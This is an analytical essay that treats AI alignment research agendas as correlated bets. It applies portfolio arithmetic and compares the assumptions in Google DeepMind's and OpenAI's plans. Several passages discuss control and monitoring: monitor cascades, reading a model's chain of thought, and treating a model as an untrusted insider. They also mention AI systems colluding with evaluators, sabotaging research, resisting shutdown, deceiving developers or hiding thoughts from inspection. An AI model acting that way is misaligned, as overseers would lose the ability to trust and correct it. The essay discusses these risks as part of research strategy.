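# Correlated Bets in AI Alignment Research and the Risk of a Methodological Monoculture

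## Research agendas as bets, and what correlation between them means

AI alignment research is the technical study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, and how to keep capable systems from causing serious harm when they don't. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) frames the problem as a question: "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?" Arb Research's third annual survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), defines the field more broadly, as any technical work meant to stop future AI systems from doing great unintended damage. This includes research on values and on following instructions, as well as methods for getting useful work out of systems that nobody trusts.

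Companies, government institutes, universities and nonprofits all do this work, and they divide it into research agendas. A research agenda is a line of work with a stated problem, a method, and a reason to think the method would help. It often spans several organizations, and its boundaries are loose, so any count of agendas depends partly on who is counting. The Arb reviewers list dozens and concede that an agenda may be held together by similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Their examples range from the tightly organized work on neural circuits at the AI company Anthropic to the enormous, leaderless effort to train better behavior into each new model.

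A research agenda is a bet because researchers commit effort to it before anyone knows whether it will work. Much alignment research aims at systems more capable than today's, whose design is uncertain. Each agenda starts from assumptions about what AI and the world will be like, and from a threat model, an account of how an AI system could come to cause serious harm. If these are wrong, the work may be useless even if it is done well. If many agendas share a mistaken assumption, they can all fail together, so a field with dozens of agendas may have far fewer independent chances of success than it has agendas.

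### Ten lines of work

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and training pushes the original model toward answers the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of the human raters with an AI system that judges answers against written principles. Dung and Mai (2025) compare seven alignment techniques in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* and call RLHF a default ingredient in training many language models.

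Other techniques respond to the worry that people will be unable to judge the work of AI systems more capable than they are. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner, on the theory that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one. In weak-to-strong generalization, researchers train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels, hoping it will become more accurate than the supervisor. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier pieces for AI assistants to solve, and researchers train a better assistant on the combined result. They then repeat the process with the new assistant.

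Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings rather than its outputs. Representation engineering is a related, more practical approach in which researchers find the pattern of internal activity associated with a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it to change the model's behavior. Scientist AI, a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, would replace goal-pursuing AI agents with a system that only explains observations and answers questions, and states its uncertainty when it does. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on basic concepts such as agency and decision-making that might help align a very powerful system. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it tends to behave, for example whether it deceives its developers or hides its abilities.

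### The portfolio argument

The case for spreading such bets goes back at least to *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, a short 2017 post by AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna. Nobody knows what design, algorithms or objectives advanced AI will have, so some of the research will probably turn out useless. Krakovna argued that if teams work from different assumptions, it is more likely that at least some of them will be right. On this view, a research portfolio should vary its assumptions, which Krakovna sorted along four axes.

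One axis is how similar future AI systems will be to present ones. A researcher who expects future AI to run on algorithms like today's will want to test today's systems, because their safety problems should carry over in more severe form. For instance, if systems that learn from rewards game them now, future ones will probably find cleverer ways to do so. A researcher who doubts the similarity will lean toward theory, or toward alternative designs that might be safe. Krakovna placed safety researchers in industry nearer the "similar" end than those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit behind the agent foundations agenda. She also noted that current systems may be worth studying even if future ones differ, since some lessons could apply to both.

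The remaining axes concern how to attack a safety problem:

- Level of abstraction. To give an AI system human values, developers could write down explicit ethical constraints, or they could set up a more abstract procedure for arriving at the right values. Krakovna suggested mixing the two. Developers might specify "breathable air" directly and leave a vague concept like harm to the abstract method; since air pollution is also a harm, each would back up the other.
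- Specification or learning. Some researchers try to define a concept outright, as in a paper on low-impact AI that broke the world down into about 20 billion variables. Others have the system learn the concept from human feedback, which is how one experiment taught an AI system to do a backflip.
- Modularity. An AI system could be a single unified agent or a set of separately trained parts that check one another. In 2017 safety work on the modular case came mostly from one researcher, Eric Drexler.

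Krakovna considers a line of research worthwhile if it helps to cover the space of reasonable assumptions. She valued MIRI's work, which was already controversial, because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. Someone who thinks MIRI is probably wrong can still accept that argument.

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had reasoned in a similar way the year before. In 2016 it reviewed five of MIRI's papers and results with the help of its technical advisors and eight outside academics. It concluded that agent foundations had made limited progress and had less potential to reduce risk than other research it might fund. It decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, but still recommended $500,000. Its reasons for the smaller grant included MIRI's highly unusual approach, including an unusually high estimate of the chance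 of catastrophic accidents, and the value of "intellectual diversity in the field". In October 2017 it recommended a further $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, the write-up of that grant, again counts MIRI's difference from other safety research in its favor, but the main new evidence was a very positive review of one MIRI result by an outstanding machine learning researcher.

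Krakovna's post gives no method for deciding which assumptions are reasonable or how much effort each deserves, and she called its placement of research groups "very approximate". All four axes concern the design of AI systems and safety methods, so two teams could be at opposite ends of every axis and still both assume, for example, that AI companies will adopt whatever safety researchers invent.

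### What makes two bets correlated

People in the field do not always mean the same thing by "correlated". *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that newer groups such as Anthropic and Redwood Research differed from MIRI but had approaches "correlated with each other". A commenter asked how, and what an uncorrelated approach would look like, since Anthropic's interpretability work seemed wildly different from agent foundations. The post's author conceded "60% of this point" and explained that the contrast was between approaches in the style of MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and those of the researcher Paul Christiano. The author was therefore grouping approaches by intellectual lineage, while the commenter was comparing methods. Neither named a condition under which the newer groups would all fail.

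Agendas overlap when they share assumptions, threat models or methods. A shared assumption is a claim about AI or the world that has to be true for two or more agendas to work. Concentration is how unevenly a field spreads its papers, people or money across agendas. Two bets are correlated if one is more likely to fail given that the other has failed. A methodological monoculture is a field in which most work depends on one family of methods and assumptions, so that one error could make most of that work fail.

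Research agendas can be correlated even when staff are not concentrated in a few of them. A field could divide its staff evenly among ten agendas that all depend on the same doubtful claim. Not every shared assumption matters, however. Nearly all alignment research assumes that advanced AI will run on computers, but this adds almost nothing to the risk of joint failure because hardly anyone doubts it.

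RLHF and debate are correlated bets, even though their methods barely overlap. An RLHF team collects ratings and fits a reward model, while a debate team sets AI systems against each other, but both need judging an answer to be easier than producing one. If it is not much easier, Dung and Mai argue, RLHF will break down in many domains before it gets far beyond human level, and a debate judge will be unable to tell which of two superhuman systems is truthful. The correlation is not perfect, because debate is meant to make judging easier, and debate judges may succeed on some questions where unaided raters fail.

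The *Shallow Review* entries on steering and inoculation prompting may be a more extreme example. Steering changes a model's internal activity or output probabilities while it runs, without retraining it. Inoculation prompting asks for mild misbehavior during training, so that a model that picks up a small vice does not generalize to large ones. Both entries list the same ten or so assumptions, word for word, including that AI progress is generally smooth and that deception is hard for a model that has had no practice at it. This is limited evidence, because the Arb reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and the identical wording may reflect how they sorted the field more than what either group of researchers would say their work relies on.

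Two teams can use the same method for different reasons. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda, 2022) collects 19 arguments for how interpretability research could reduce the risk from AI. One team might want to inspect finished models for deception before release, while another might want to use the same tools during training so that a model never becomes deceptive. A survey that sorts by method would group the two teams together, and they do share a way to fail, because neither approach can work if nobody can understand a model's internals.

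But the two teams could also fail for different reasons. Nanda preferred inspection, arguing that training a model against a tool may break the tool. Others in a small discussion group preferred training with the tool, because it could steer a model away from deception before the model became good at it, whereas a sophisticated deceiver might learn to avoid suspicious thoughts under inspection. If either argument is right, one team fails and the other may succeed. Teams with more modest aims depend on fewer assumptions. Pragmatic interpretability, as the Arb reviewers call it, uses lightweight tools to monitor models for problems such as hidden goals, and could work even if researchers can never fully explain how a model works.

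A shared assumption also makes bets succeed together. If judging is easier than producing, RLHF and debate both benefit. When an assumption is very likely to be true, it can make sense for many people to build on it. Even the forum post that criticized correlated approaches says the winning one might come from "deeper searching along the existing paths".

Some bets may be most useful in the situations where others fail. Open Philanthropy reported a strong consensus among its advisors that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. The agenda is therefore a kind of insurance, though it becomes less valuable the longer deep learning keeps advancing. It guards against the possibility that advanced AI will come from a different approach, in which case many techniques built for neural networks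 might not carry over.

### Research programs and finished safeguards

People in this debate often confuse the question of whether the field's research programs will fail together over a period of years with that of whether the finished safeguards in a single AI system will fail together while it is running.

A research program fails if it never yields a technique that works, yields one too late, or yields one that nobody adopts, while a safeguard fails if the system does harm despite it. Dung and Mai study safeguards and define a failure mode as a condition under which a technique has a real chance of not providing safety. They ask which techniques share failure modes because developers increasingly rely on defense in depth, which means using several protections at once so that harm occurs only if all of them fail.

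The answers to the two questions can differ. Separate teams could bring RLAIF and debate to maturity, and both techniques might still break in use because AI systems collude. The AI evaluator could collude with the model it is evaluating, and the two debaters could collude with each other. The reverse can also happen. Dung and Mai judge that Scientist AI and iterated amplification would each be much more expensive than standard training or perform much worse. Companies might therefore decline both. The two research efforts would then have failed together, but we would have learned little about whether the techniques would break under the same conditions in use.

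Two techniques that work separately may not work together in one system. According to Dung and Mai, RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalization and interpretability combine easily with current training methods, whereas debate and iterated amplification assume that a model acquires its capabilities and its alignment in the same process. A technique that cannot be combined with the others may still be worth having in reserve. If AI systems trained in the usual way began to resist being shut down, for example, developers would benefit greatly from having already worked out another way to train them, but only if they noticed the problem while they could still switch.

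## The arithmetic of correlated bets

The standard account of diversification comes from a finance paper, Markowitz's *Portfolio Selection* (1952), which measures a portfolio's risk by its variance, the average squared distance between its return and its expected return. Variance depends on how much each holding's return fluctuates and how closely the returns move together. In Markowitz's example, sixty different railway stocks are less diversified than a portfolio of the same size spread over railroads, utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time.

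The formula is simplest when an investor divides money equally among n holdings that all have the same variance, σ², and every pair has the same correlation, ρ. The variance of the whole portfolio is then

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

Adding holdings shrinks only the part divided by n, so the variance falls toward a floor of ρσ². Suppose each stock has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 20% and each pair has a correlation of 0.25. A portfolio of ten stocks then has a standard deviation of 11.4% and a portfolio of a hundred has one of 10.1%, but adding more stocks can't bring it below 10%. In *Markowitz Revisited* (1976), Markowitz called this limit the "law of the average covariance". An investor close to the floor can reduce risk much further only by finding holdings that are less correlated with the rest.

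### Why research differs from investing

An investor's return is the sum of what the holdings earn, but the value of research often depends only on the best result. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) argued in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that when several teams look for the same kind of thing, such as a cheaper way to make a product, society uses only the best of what they find. If two teams' results are worth x₁ and x₂, society gains the larger of the two rather than their sum. A funder who wants one alignment method that works is in roughly this position, and should care about the chance that every method fails. Krakovna's argument for a portfolio was also about this chance.

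When only the best result counts, diversifying research can help even a funder who doesn't mind risk. This differs from investing in stocks, where, as Markowitz pointed out, an investor who cares only about expected return should put everything into the single best one. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model of research, lowering the correlation between two projects raises a risk-neutral funder's expected payoff, as long as each project's own prospects stay the same. The model also assumes that more unusual projects cost more, so the best portfolio usually stops short of the greatest possible diversity.

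Research funders also lack the data that investors have. Markowitz suggested estimating correlations from past returns and then adjusting them by judgment. This is a lot of work even with good records, since a portfolio of 100 stocks has 4,950 pairs, as Kritzman (2003) points out in *The Nobel Prize*. Forty research agendas would have 780 pairs, and no agenda has a price or a history of returns.

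Analysts in other fields who lacked data on correlations have borrowed figures from elsewhere or assumed them. Sakamoto, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers*, estimated how start-ups' fortunes move together from the returns of publicly traded firms, then scaled the average correlation to 0.12, a figure inspired by models of loan defaults. *The estimated annual financial impact of gene therapy in the United States* assumed a 90% correlation between drug programs that use similar technology, though its results depended little on that number. Even without estimates for alignment agendas, modeling a reason for the correlation directly can show how the arithmetic works.

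### Five agendas and one assumption

Different research agendas sometimes depend on the same claim about AI. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an earlier edition of the Arb survey, reported that the big AI companies seemed to be relying heavily on scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. It said these methods work only if capabilities do not jump suddenly and training does not teach models wrong lessons that later training cannot undo.

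The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. The shared assumption holds with probability 0.6. If it holds, each agenda works with probability 0.5, independently of the others; if it doesn't, none of them works. (Two independent assumptions with a 0.77 chance each would have much the same effect, because both would hold about 0.6 of the time.)

Each agenda then has a 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 chance of working. Any two agendas both work with probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, compared with 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 if they were independent. The difference, 0.06, is the covariance. Dividing it by the variance of one agenda's outcome, 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, gives a correlation of only about 0.29.

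That modest correlation has a large effect. The chance that at least one of the five works is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 0.58, compared with 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83 if the agendas were independent. The chance of total failure rises from 0.17 to 0.42, even though each agenda is just as promising as before. The expected number of successes is 1.5 in both cases, but correlated agendas tend to succeed together. When at least one succeeds, the average number of successes is 2.6, compared with 1.8 for independent agendas, and if one success is enough, the extra ones are mostly wasted.

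The effective number of independent bets measures the loss from correlation. It is the number of independent agendas, each with a 0.30 chance of working, that would give the same chance of at least one success as the correlated agendas. If p is the chance that a given agenda works and P is the chance that at least one of the correlated agendas does, the effective number is ln(1 − P)/ln(1 − p).

| Number of agendas | Chance that any works (shared assumption) | Chance that any works (independent) | Effective number of independent bets |
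|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 2.6 |

The five agendas are worth about 2.4 independent bets. Adding more agendas of this kind can never raise the chance of success above 0.60, because they all fail if the assumption is false, so even an unlimited number would be worth less than 2.6 independent bets. Under the financial formula, which is based on variance, n correlated holdings are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, a figure that approaches 3.5 in this example as n grows. A funder who used that formula here would overvalue a large number of similar agendas.

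Suppose the funder replaces the fifth agenda with an outsider that doesn't need the shared assumption but has only a 0.10 chance of working. At least one of the remaining four works with probability 0.56, and the outsider has a 0.10 chance of working in the other 0.44 of cases, so the chance that at least one agenda works rises from 0.58 to 0.61. The fifth agenda was three times as likely to work as the outsider, but in most cases where it worked, at least one of the other four would have worked too. Any independent outsider with more than about a 0.043 chance of working would have been a better choice than the fifth agenda.

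An outsider is worth even more if it works only when the shared assumption is false. Dasgupta and Maskin note that such negative correlation can occur in basic research, where sometimes only one approach is right and nobody knows in advance which. If the outsider's 0.10 chance fell entirely in cases where the assumption fails, the total would be 0.66. Agent foundations may be an outsider of this kind, because it serves as insurance against surprises about deep learning.

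The same numbers also support a good deal of concentration. A funder who can afford only one agenda should choose one with a 0.30 chance of success. The second and third should also come from the mainstream group. A second mainstream agenda adds 0.15 to the chance of success, compared with 0.07 for the outsider, and a third adds 0.075, compared with 0.055. The outsider becomes the better choice only from the fourth agenda on. The philosopher Philip Kitcher used similar diminishing returns in his model of how scientists should divide their effort.

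Whether the swap helps also depends on how confident the funder is in the assumption. If the funder gives it a 0.95 chance of being true, the five mainstream agendas succeed with probability 0.92, and swapping one of them for the outsider lowers this to 0.90. With the other numbers unchanged, the swap improves the odds only if the assumption's chance of being true is below 0.80. Two people who agree on everything else about the field could therefore disagree about diversifying it because one is 70% sure of the assumption and the other is 90% sure.

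### Weaker assumptions and smaller correlations

The ceiling of 0.60 exists because the model treats the assumption as strictly necessary, which many real assumptions are not. Debate, for instance, might still help with some questions even if judging answers turns out to be no easier than producing them. Suppose each of the five agendas keeps a 0.05 chance of working when the assumption fails, independently of the others. The chance that any works rises from 0.58 to 0.67, and with twenty such agendas it would be 0.86. A critic who argues that the field lacks diversity therefore has to show that nearly all its agendas would fail without some premise, rather than just be less likely to work, or that their remaining chances would depend on another shared premise.

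On the other hand, even a small correlation can greatly reduce the chance of several successes when there are many bets and each is a long shot. Lo (2021), in *Can Financial Economics Cure Cancer?*, imagines a fund that backs 150 cancer drug programs, each with a 5% chance of success. If the programs are independent, the fund has a 98.18% chance of at least three successes. But suppose that every program depends on the same biological hypothesis, which has a 50% chance of being true, and that each has a 10% chance of success if the hypothesis is true and no chance otherwise. Each program still has a 5% chance of success, and the correlation between any two is only about 0.05, yet the chance of at least three successes falls to about 50%.

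Correlations can also change. The neuroscientist Kenneth Kosik, who worked with Lo on a similar fund for Alzheimer's drugs, called for more basic research partly to "decrease the correlation among projects" (UC Santa Barbara, *A Cure for Alzheimer's Requires a Parallel Team Effort*). For alignment, this would mean funding theory and early experiments that might produce agendas with different premises, as well as choosing among existing ones.

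The venture capital model has no single assumption that decides whether every bet fails, and its results are more mixed. Sakamoto and colleagues simulated 40 start-ups, each with a 4% chance of becoming a huge success. The chance of no such success was 19.6% if the start-ups were independent and 32.4% if they were all in one industry. Spreading them over five industries reduced it to 29.2%, but adding the effects of shared geography and similar founders raised it to 32.5%. A portfolio that is diverse in one respect may still be correlated in others, just as agendas with different methods may share a threat model.

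In the same simulations, diversifying into much weaker bets raised the risk of having no huge success. A portfolio entirely of Californian AI companies with experienced founders had a 28.6% chance of producing none. Spreading the investments over three industries and two states, with equally experienced founders, lowered this only to 28.0%. For the most diverse portfolio the chance was 37.5%, mainly because half of its founders were first-timers, who were assigned lower odds of success. These results depend on assumed odds and correlations, but they suggest that being different is not enough reason to fund a research agenda.

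### When success needs several parts

All of this assumes that one success is enough. If a safe system needs both of two parts to work, correlation helps. Two agendas that share the assumption both work with probability 0.15, against 0.09 if they were independent. The chance that at least one of two bets works is the sum of their separate chances minus the chance that both work, so correlation raises the chance of joint success by 0.06 and lowers the chance of at least one success by the same amount.

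The more successes the field needs, the better correlation looks. The chance that at least two of the five agendas work is 0.49 with the shared assumption and 0.47 without it. The chance that at least three work is 0.30 with the assumption and 0.16 without it. Sakamoto and colleagues found a similar reversal. Correlation made a portfolio more likely to have no huge successes, but also slightly more likely to have three or more.

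Some problems do need several parts. Lo describes AIDS treatment as a combination of drugs that are not very effective individually but together make a deadly disease manageable. An alignment plan might similarly need both a tool that detects deception and a training method that removes it. Defense in depth differs because one working safeguard is enough. However, Dung and Mai note that adding safeguards with identical failure modes gives no extra protection.

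When a plan needs several parts, there is good reason to build those parts on consistent assumptions, but that gives little reason to build every plan on the same ones. Suppose four agendas form two plans, each of which works only if both of its parts do, and suppose that assumptions hold independently, each with probability 0.6. If all four agendas share one assumption, the chance that at least one plan works is 0.26. If each plan has its own assumption, the chance is 0.28. If each plan combines one part that needs the first assumption with one that needs the second, the chance falls to 0.16. A funder should therefore favor plans whose parts share assumptions, and choose plans that rest on different assumptions from each other. With only two plans, sharing one assumption across both lowers the chance of success slightly, while mixing assumptions within each plan lowers it much more.

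### When half an agenda is worth nothing

An alignment technique may be useless until it is mature. If reaching maturity takes fifty researchers and the field has fifty, dividing them between two agendas could guarantee that both fail. Dasgupta and Maskin, who argue for parallel research, acknowledge that society should pursue a single project if increasing returns to scale outweigh the benefits of diversification.

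This objection is strong for a small field. In a larger one, it mostly affects how a funder should diversify. Suppose each of the five agendas has exactly the staff it needs and a smaller team achieves nothing. Taking a few people from each to staff the outsider would make all five fail and leave the field with a 0.10 chance of success. Closing the fifth agenda and moving its whole team to the outsider would give the 0.61 chance calculated earlier. Increasing returns therefore favor a few fully staffed agendas with different assumptions over many small ones.

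A funder might instead close the fifth agenda and use its staff to strengthen one of the other four. At best, the larger team would be certain to succeed if the shared assumption holds. The field's chance of success would then be 0.60, slightly lower than if the fifth agenda had stayed open. Even very steep returns to scale cannot raise a group of agendas' chance of success above the chance that their shared assumption is true. But if the fifth agenda's chance of success were below about 0.086, the field would have a better chance with a larger team that strong.

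The model also leaves out differences in researchers' skills. Somebody who is excellent at interpretability may be mediocre at mathematical theory, so moving that person wastes some of their expertise. If the transferred team were half as good at the outsider's work, and its chance of success fell from 0.10 to 0.05, the swap would barely be worth making. Diversifying through new researchers who already prefer a neglected approach usually wastes less expertise than persuading established ones to leave a popular one.

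### When an assumption can be tested early

A field could also concentrate on its most promising agendas, test their shared assumption as soon as possible, and switch if it turns out to be false. In the running example, suppose that all five teams could then switch to agendas like the outsider, each with an independent 0.10 chance of working. At least one would work with probability 0.41, which would raise the field's overall chance of success from 0.58 to about 0.75, compared with 0.61 from backing one outsider in advance without a later switch. If the teams were certain to be able to switch, backing the outsider early would slightly lower the overall chance, from 0.75 to 0.73.

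A timely switch is far from certain in alignment research. Some assumptions concern systems that do not exist yet, so a decisive test may come only when little time is left to act on it. Teams also need another agenda to switch to, and one that nobody has worked on may take years to develop. The funder should back the outsider early unless the chance of a timely switch is above about 0.63. This calculation leaves out the benefit of maintaining an approach that others could later join, which would make early support more attractive.

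Economists have studied a similar choice between trying several approaches at once and trying them one after another. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, reworks an example by the economist Richard Nelson in which an air force wants a new fighter plane. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a 60% chance of revealing a poor one, which needs $100 million and 50 months. The averages come out as follows:

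| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two prototypes at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

Going in sequence saves money because the air force can stop as soon as it finds a good design, but it takes longer. Scherer finds that the case for going in sequence is stronger when researchers can learn from early failures, and the case for parallel work is stronger when getting a result sooner is worth more. In another of Scherer's calculations, splitting the experiments into two rounds was substantially more profitable than running them all at once, but further rounds added little.

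Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, concluded that parallel work makes most sense when the advance sought is large, when the best approach is very unclear, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. Alignment research aimed at far more capable systems meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on the agenda. A small team can explore a theoretical idea cheaply, but a new way of training advanced models may need large, expensive experiments before anyone can tell whether it is promising.

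The American atomic bomb project met the first two conditions and was in a hurry. According to Scherer, in May 1942 the authorities were backing five ways of producing fissile material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and they took four into production. Opinion about which was most promising changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, separating uranium in centrifuges was one of the two favorites. It proved intractable, and the government canceled the planned plant in November 1942. Gaseous diffusion, the other favorite, and electromagnetic separation together produced the material for the Hiroshima bomb. Centrifuges eventually worked and became the method poorer countries preferred, but a wartime program that had relied on them alone would have had to start again.

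## What the published agendas of labs, governments and nonprofits share

The five agendas in the worked example were designed to share an assumption, but real agendas seldom list their assumptions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the fullest list. It sets out five core assumptions and discusses what would follow if the first were wrong. Its approach is meant for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that does at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

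Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a closely comparable document. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* is a statement of principles, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists OpenAI's public alignment agenda as "None". Anthropic has spread its plans over several documents, including a 2023 statement of its core views and a later list of recommended research directions. For xAI and Meta, the review lists risk frameworks but no alignment agenda.

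A company's published plan is an imperfect guide to what its researchers do. The reviewers quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on". But the plan is still the best evidence of what the company thinks must be true for its approach to make sense.

### Five assumptions in the companies' plans

The table compares the two companies' documents on five assumptions. The last row covers what the Arb reviewers call iterative alignment, the everyday work by teams at most AI companies to improve a model by adjusting its training and outputs. "Stated" means the claim appears explicitly, and "implied" means the plan would make little sense without it.

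| Agenda | Future systems resemble today's | Progress is gradual | AI will do much of the alignment research | Judging work is easier than doing it | Internals or reasoning can be read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (Shah and colleagues) | Stated: AI will "continue to be developed within the current paradigm" | Stated: no "large discontinuous jumps" | Stated as a help, not the aim: "a way to accelerate alignment research" | Stated: people get "the relatively easier task" of checking flaws | Hoped for: interpretability is "still quite nascent" |
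| OpenAI | Implied: developers should "learn from the current system" | Stated: AGI is "one point along a series of systems" | Implied: "increased intelligence can be harnessed to align superintelligence" | Implied: AI critiques improve people's "ability to notice flaws" | Absent from the principles, stated in 2026: "a core pillar of our safety cases" |
| Iterative alignment (*Shallow review*) | Stated: language models "might scale to AGI" | Stated: "things are generally smooth" | Absent | Absent, though RLHF needs it | Tentative: "Maybe assume that thoughts are translucent" |

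Google DeepMind's first assumption is broad enough to include systems very unlike a chatbot. Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm as more computing power and data, learning and search to exploit them, and better algorithms. OpenAI is more guarded and calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive for future systems".

The assumption that AI progress will continue within the current paradigm could be false in two ways. If progress stalls, much of Google DeepMind's safety research will matter less, but so will the danger it was meant to prevent. Shah and colleagues say that their approach would then "fail relatively gracefully". If a new paradigm replaces the current one, many of their plans will no longer be appropriate and they will have to rethink the whole approach. Funders should worry about joint failure only in the second case.

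Shah and colleagues think the current paradigm is unlikely to be replaced in the near future. It has a head start in expertise and capital, no mature rival shows similar promise, and its continued progress weakens the incentive to look for alternatives. These are good reasons to expect it to last for some years, though their detailed argument covers only the five years to 2030, but weaker reasons for the field as a whole to neglect the possibility of a replacement. If few people are looking for another paradigm, little work will go into making one safe.

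### Two meanings of gradual

OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive suddenly rather than gradually, in a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It therefore treated the systems of the day with more caution than their abilities seemed to call for, which is why it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. OpenAI now believes that the way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and learn from it. The same release can look reckless to people who expect a sudden jump and responsible to people who expect gradual progress, as OpenAI says happened with ChatGPT.

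Both companies state the assumption but mean different things by it. OpenAI hopes that a steady series of releases will give society time to adapt. Shah and colleagues assume only that capabilities will not leap ahead of the computing power and research effort that go into them. They set no limit on the speed of progress, because AI systems that automate research could accelerate it in a feedback loop.

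If automated research compressed ten years of progress into one without skipping any steps, Google DeepMind's assumption that progress won't come in sudden jumps would still hold, though its researchers would have very little time to react. OpenAI's plan to let society adjust between releases would be much harder to carry out. A survey that recorded only whether each company expects gradual progress would count this as one shared assumption and overstate how correlated the two plans are.

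Google DeepMind relies on progress being gradual when it decides which problems to leave for later. Shah and colleagues prepare for capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next few increases in scale. They put off the novel risks of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and goal drift, in which a system's aims change as it reasons and learns while running. If capabilities leapt past the planned range, the techniques might all work as intended and still leave these problems unsolved.

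### Who does the research, and who checks it

OpenAI has long put the most weight on automating alignment research. Its 2022 plan was to train AI assistants with human feedback until they were better than people at alignment research, then use them to align more powerful successors. The company was not seeking a solution that would work for systems of any capability. As of September 2026, it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

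Shah and colleagues distinguish their approach from this one by treating automation as a way to speed up the work rather than as the primary aim. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because they too expect automated researchers to take over before anyone builds superintelligence. In this process, which they call bootstrapping, AI systems that people have already aligned would design and align the next ones better than people could.

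Google DeepMind's plan has two lines of defense, and bootstrapping depends on only the first, which is to train a model that has the intended goals. The second, often called AI control, is to treat the model as an untrusted insider, with monitoring and restricted access, so that it can do little damage if the training has failed. Shah and colleagues point out that this second line cannot support bootstrapping. Control might prevent a model from causing a disaster, but it would not make the model try its best at research, and sabotage of novel research is hard to spot. If the training fails, the plan for superintelligence fails too, even if the safeguards hold.

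The assumption about judging affects both lines of defense. Shah and colleagues illustrate it with a legal contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check all of it, but if a second AI system points to a flaw in a few lines, a person can quickly judge whether the flaw is real. This method and debate are both examples of amplified oversight, Google DeepMind's term for using AI to help people supervise AI.

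Shah and colleagues compare this to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. They note that some problems are hard even to check, and that AI systems may behave in ways too complicated for people to evaluate. Amplified oversight is supposed to break such cases into questions that people can answer. They call this a hypothesis and concede that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions. In that case, they would try to model the bias and correct for it.

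Google DeepMind would use amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge a model's work, first to train the model and then to monitor it. Monitors that use few resources would scan everything the model does and pass the most suspicious cases to monitors that use more, which could include the full oversight process. If people cannot judge a superhuman system's work even with AI help, both the training signal and the most capable monitor suffer. The two lines of defense, training the model and then monitoring and restricting it, are therefore correlated. Access restrictions avoid this problem, because a limit on which files a model can open works whether or not anyone can judge the model's reasoning.

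### Reading what a model thinks

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read this chain of thought for signs of deception. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) calls this "a new and fragile opportunity". People who disagree about how to build AI signed the paper. They include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, along with people from several nonprofits and Yoshua Bengio, whose Scientist AI is one of the main alternatives to the companies' approach.

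OpenAI depends to some extent on being able to monitor its models through their chain of thought. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a paper by its researchers, describes monitorability as a core pillar of the company's safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe, and reports that the company has so far relied partly on chain of thought for it. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor in this way as they become more intelligent. Google DeepMind is also keen to preserve this kind of monitoring. In an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan call the chain of thought a window into a model's reasoning that developers must try to keep open.

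OpenAI's earlier statement of principles describes chain-of-thought models as a new paradigm that the company wanted to study, but it does not mention reading a model's reasoning as a safeguard. An assumption can quickly become important to several organizations when a new kind of model makes it convenient, so a comparison of agendas from even two years earlier would have missed this one.

### Threat models and methods

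Shah and colleagues sort risks into four kinds. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Mistakes are harms the system does not foresee, and structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organizations and AI systems. Their plan covers misuse and misalignment. They think ordinary safety engineering can handle most mistakes, and that structural risks need new norms and institutions more than new techniques.

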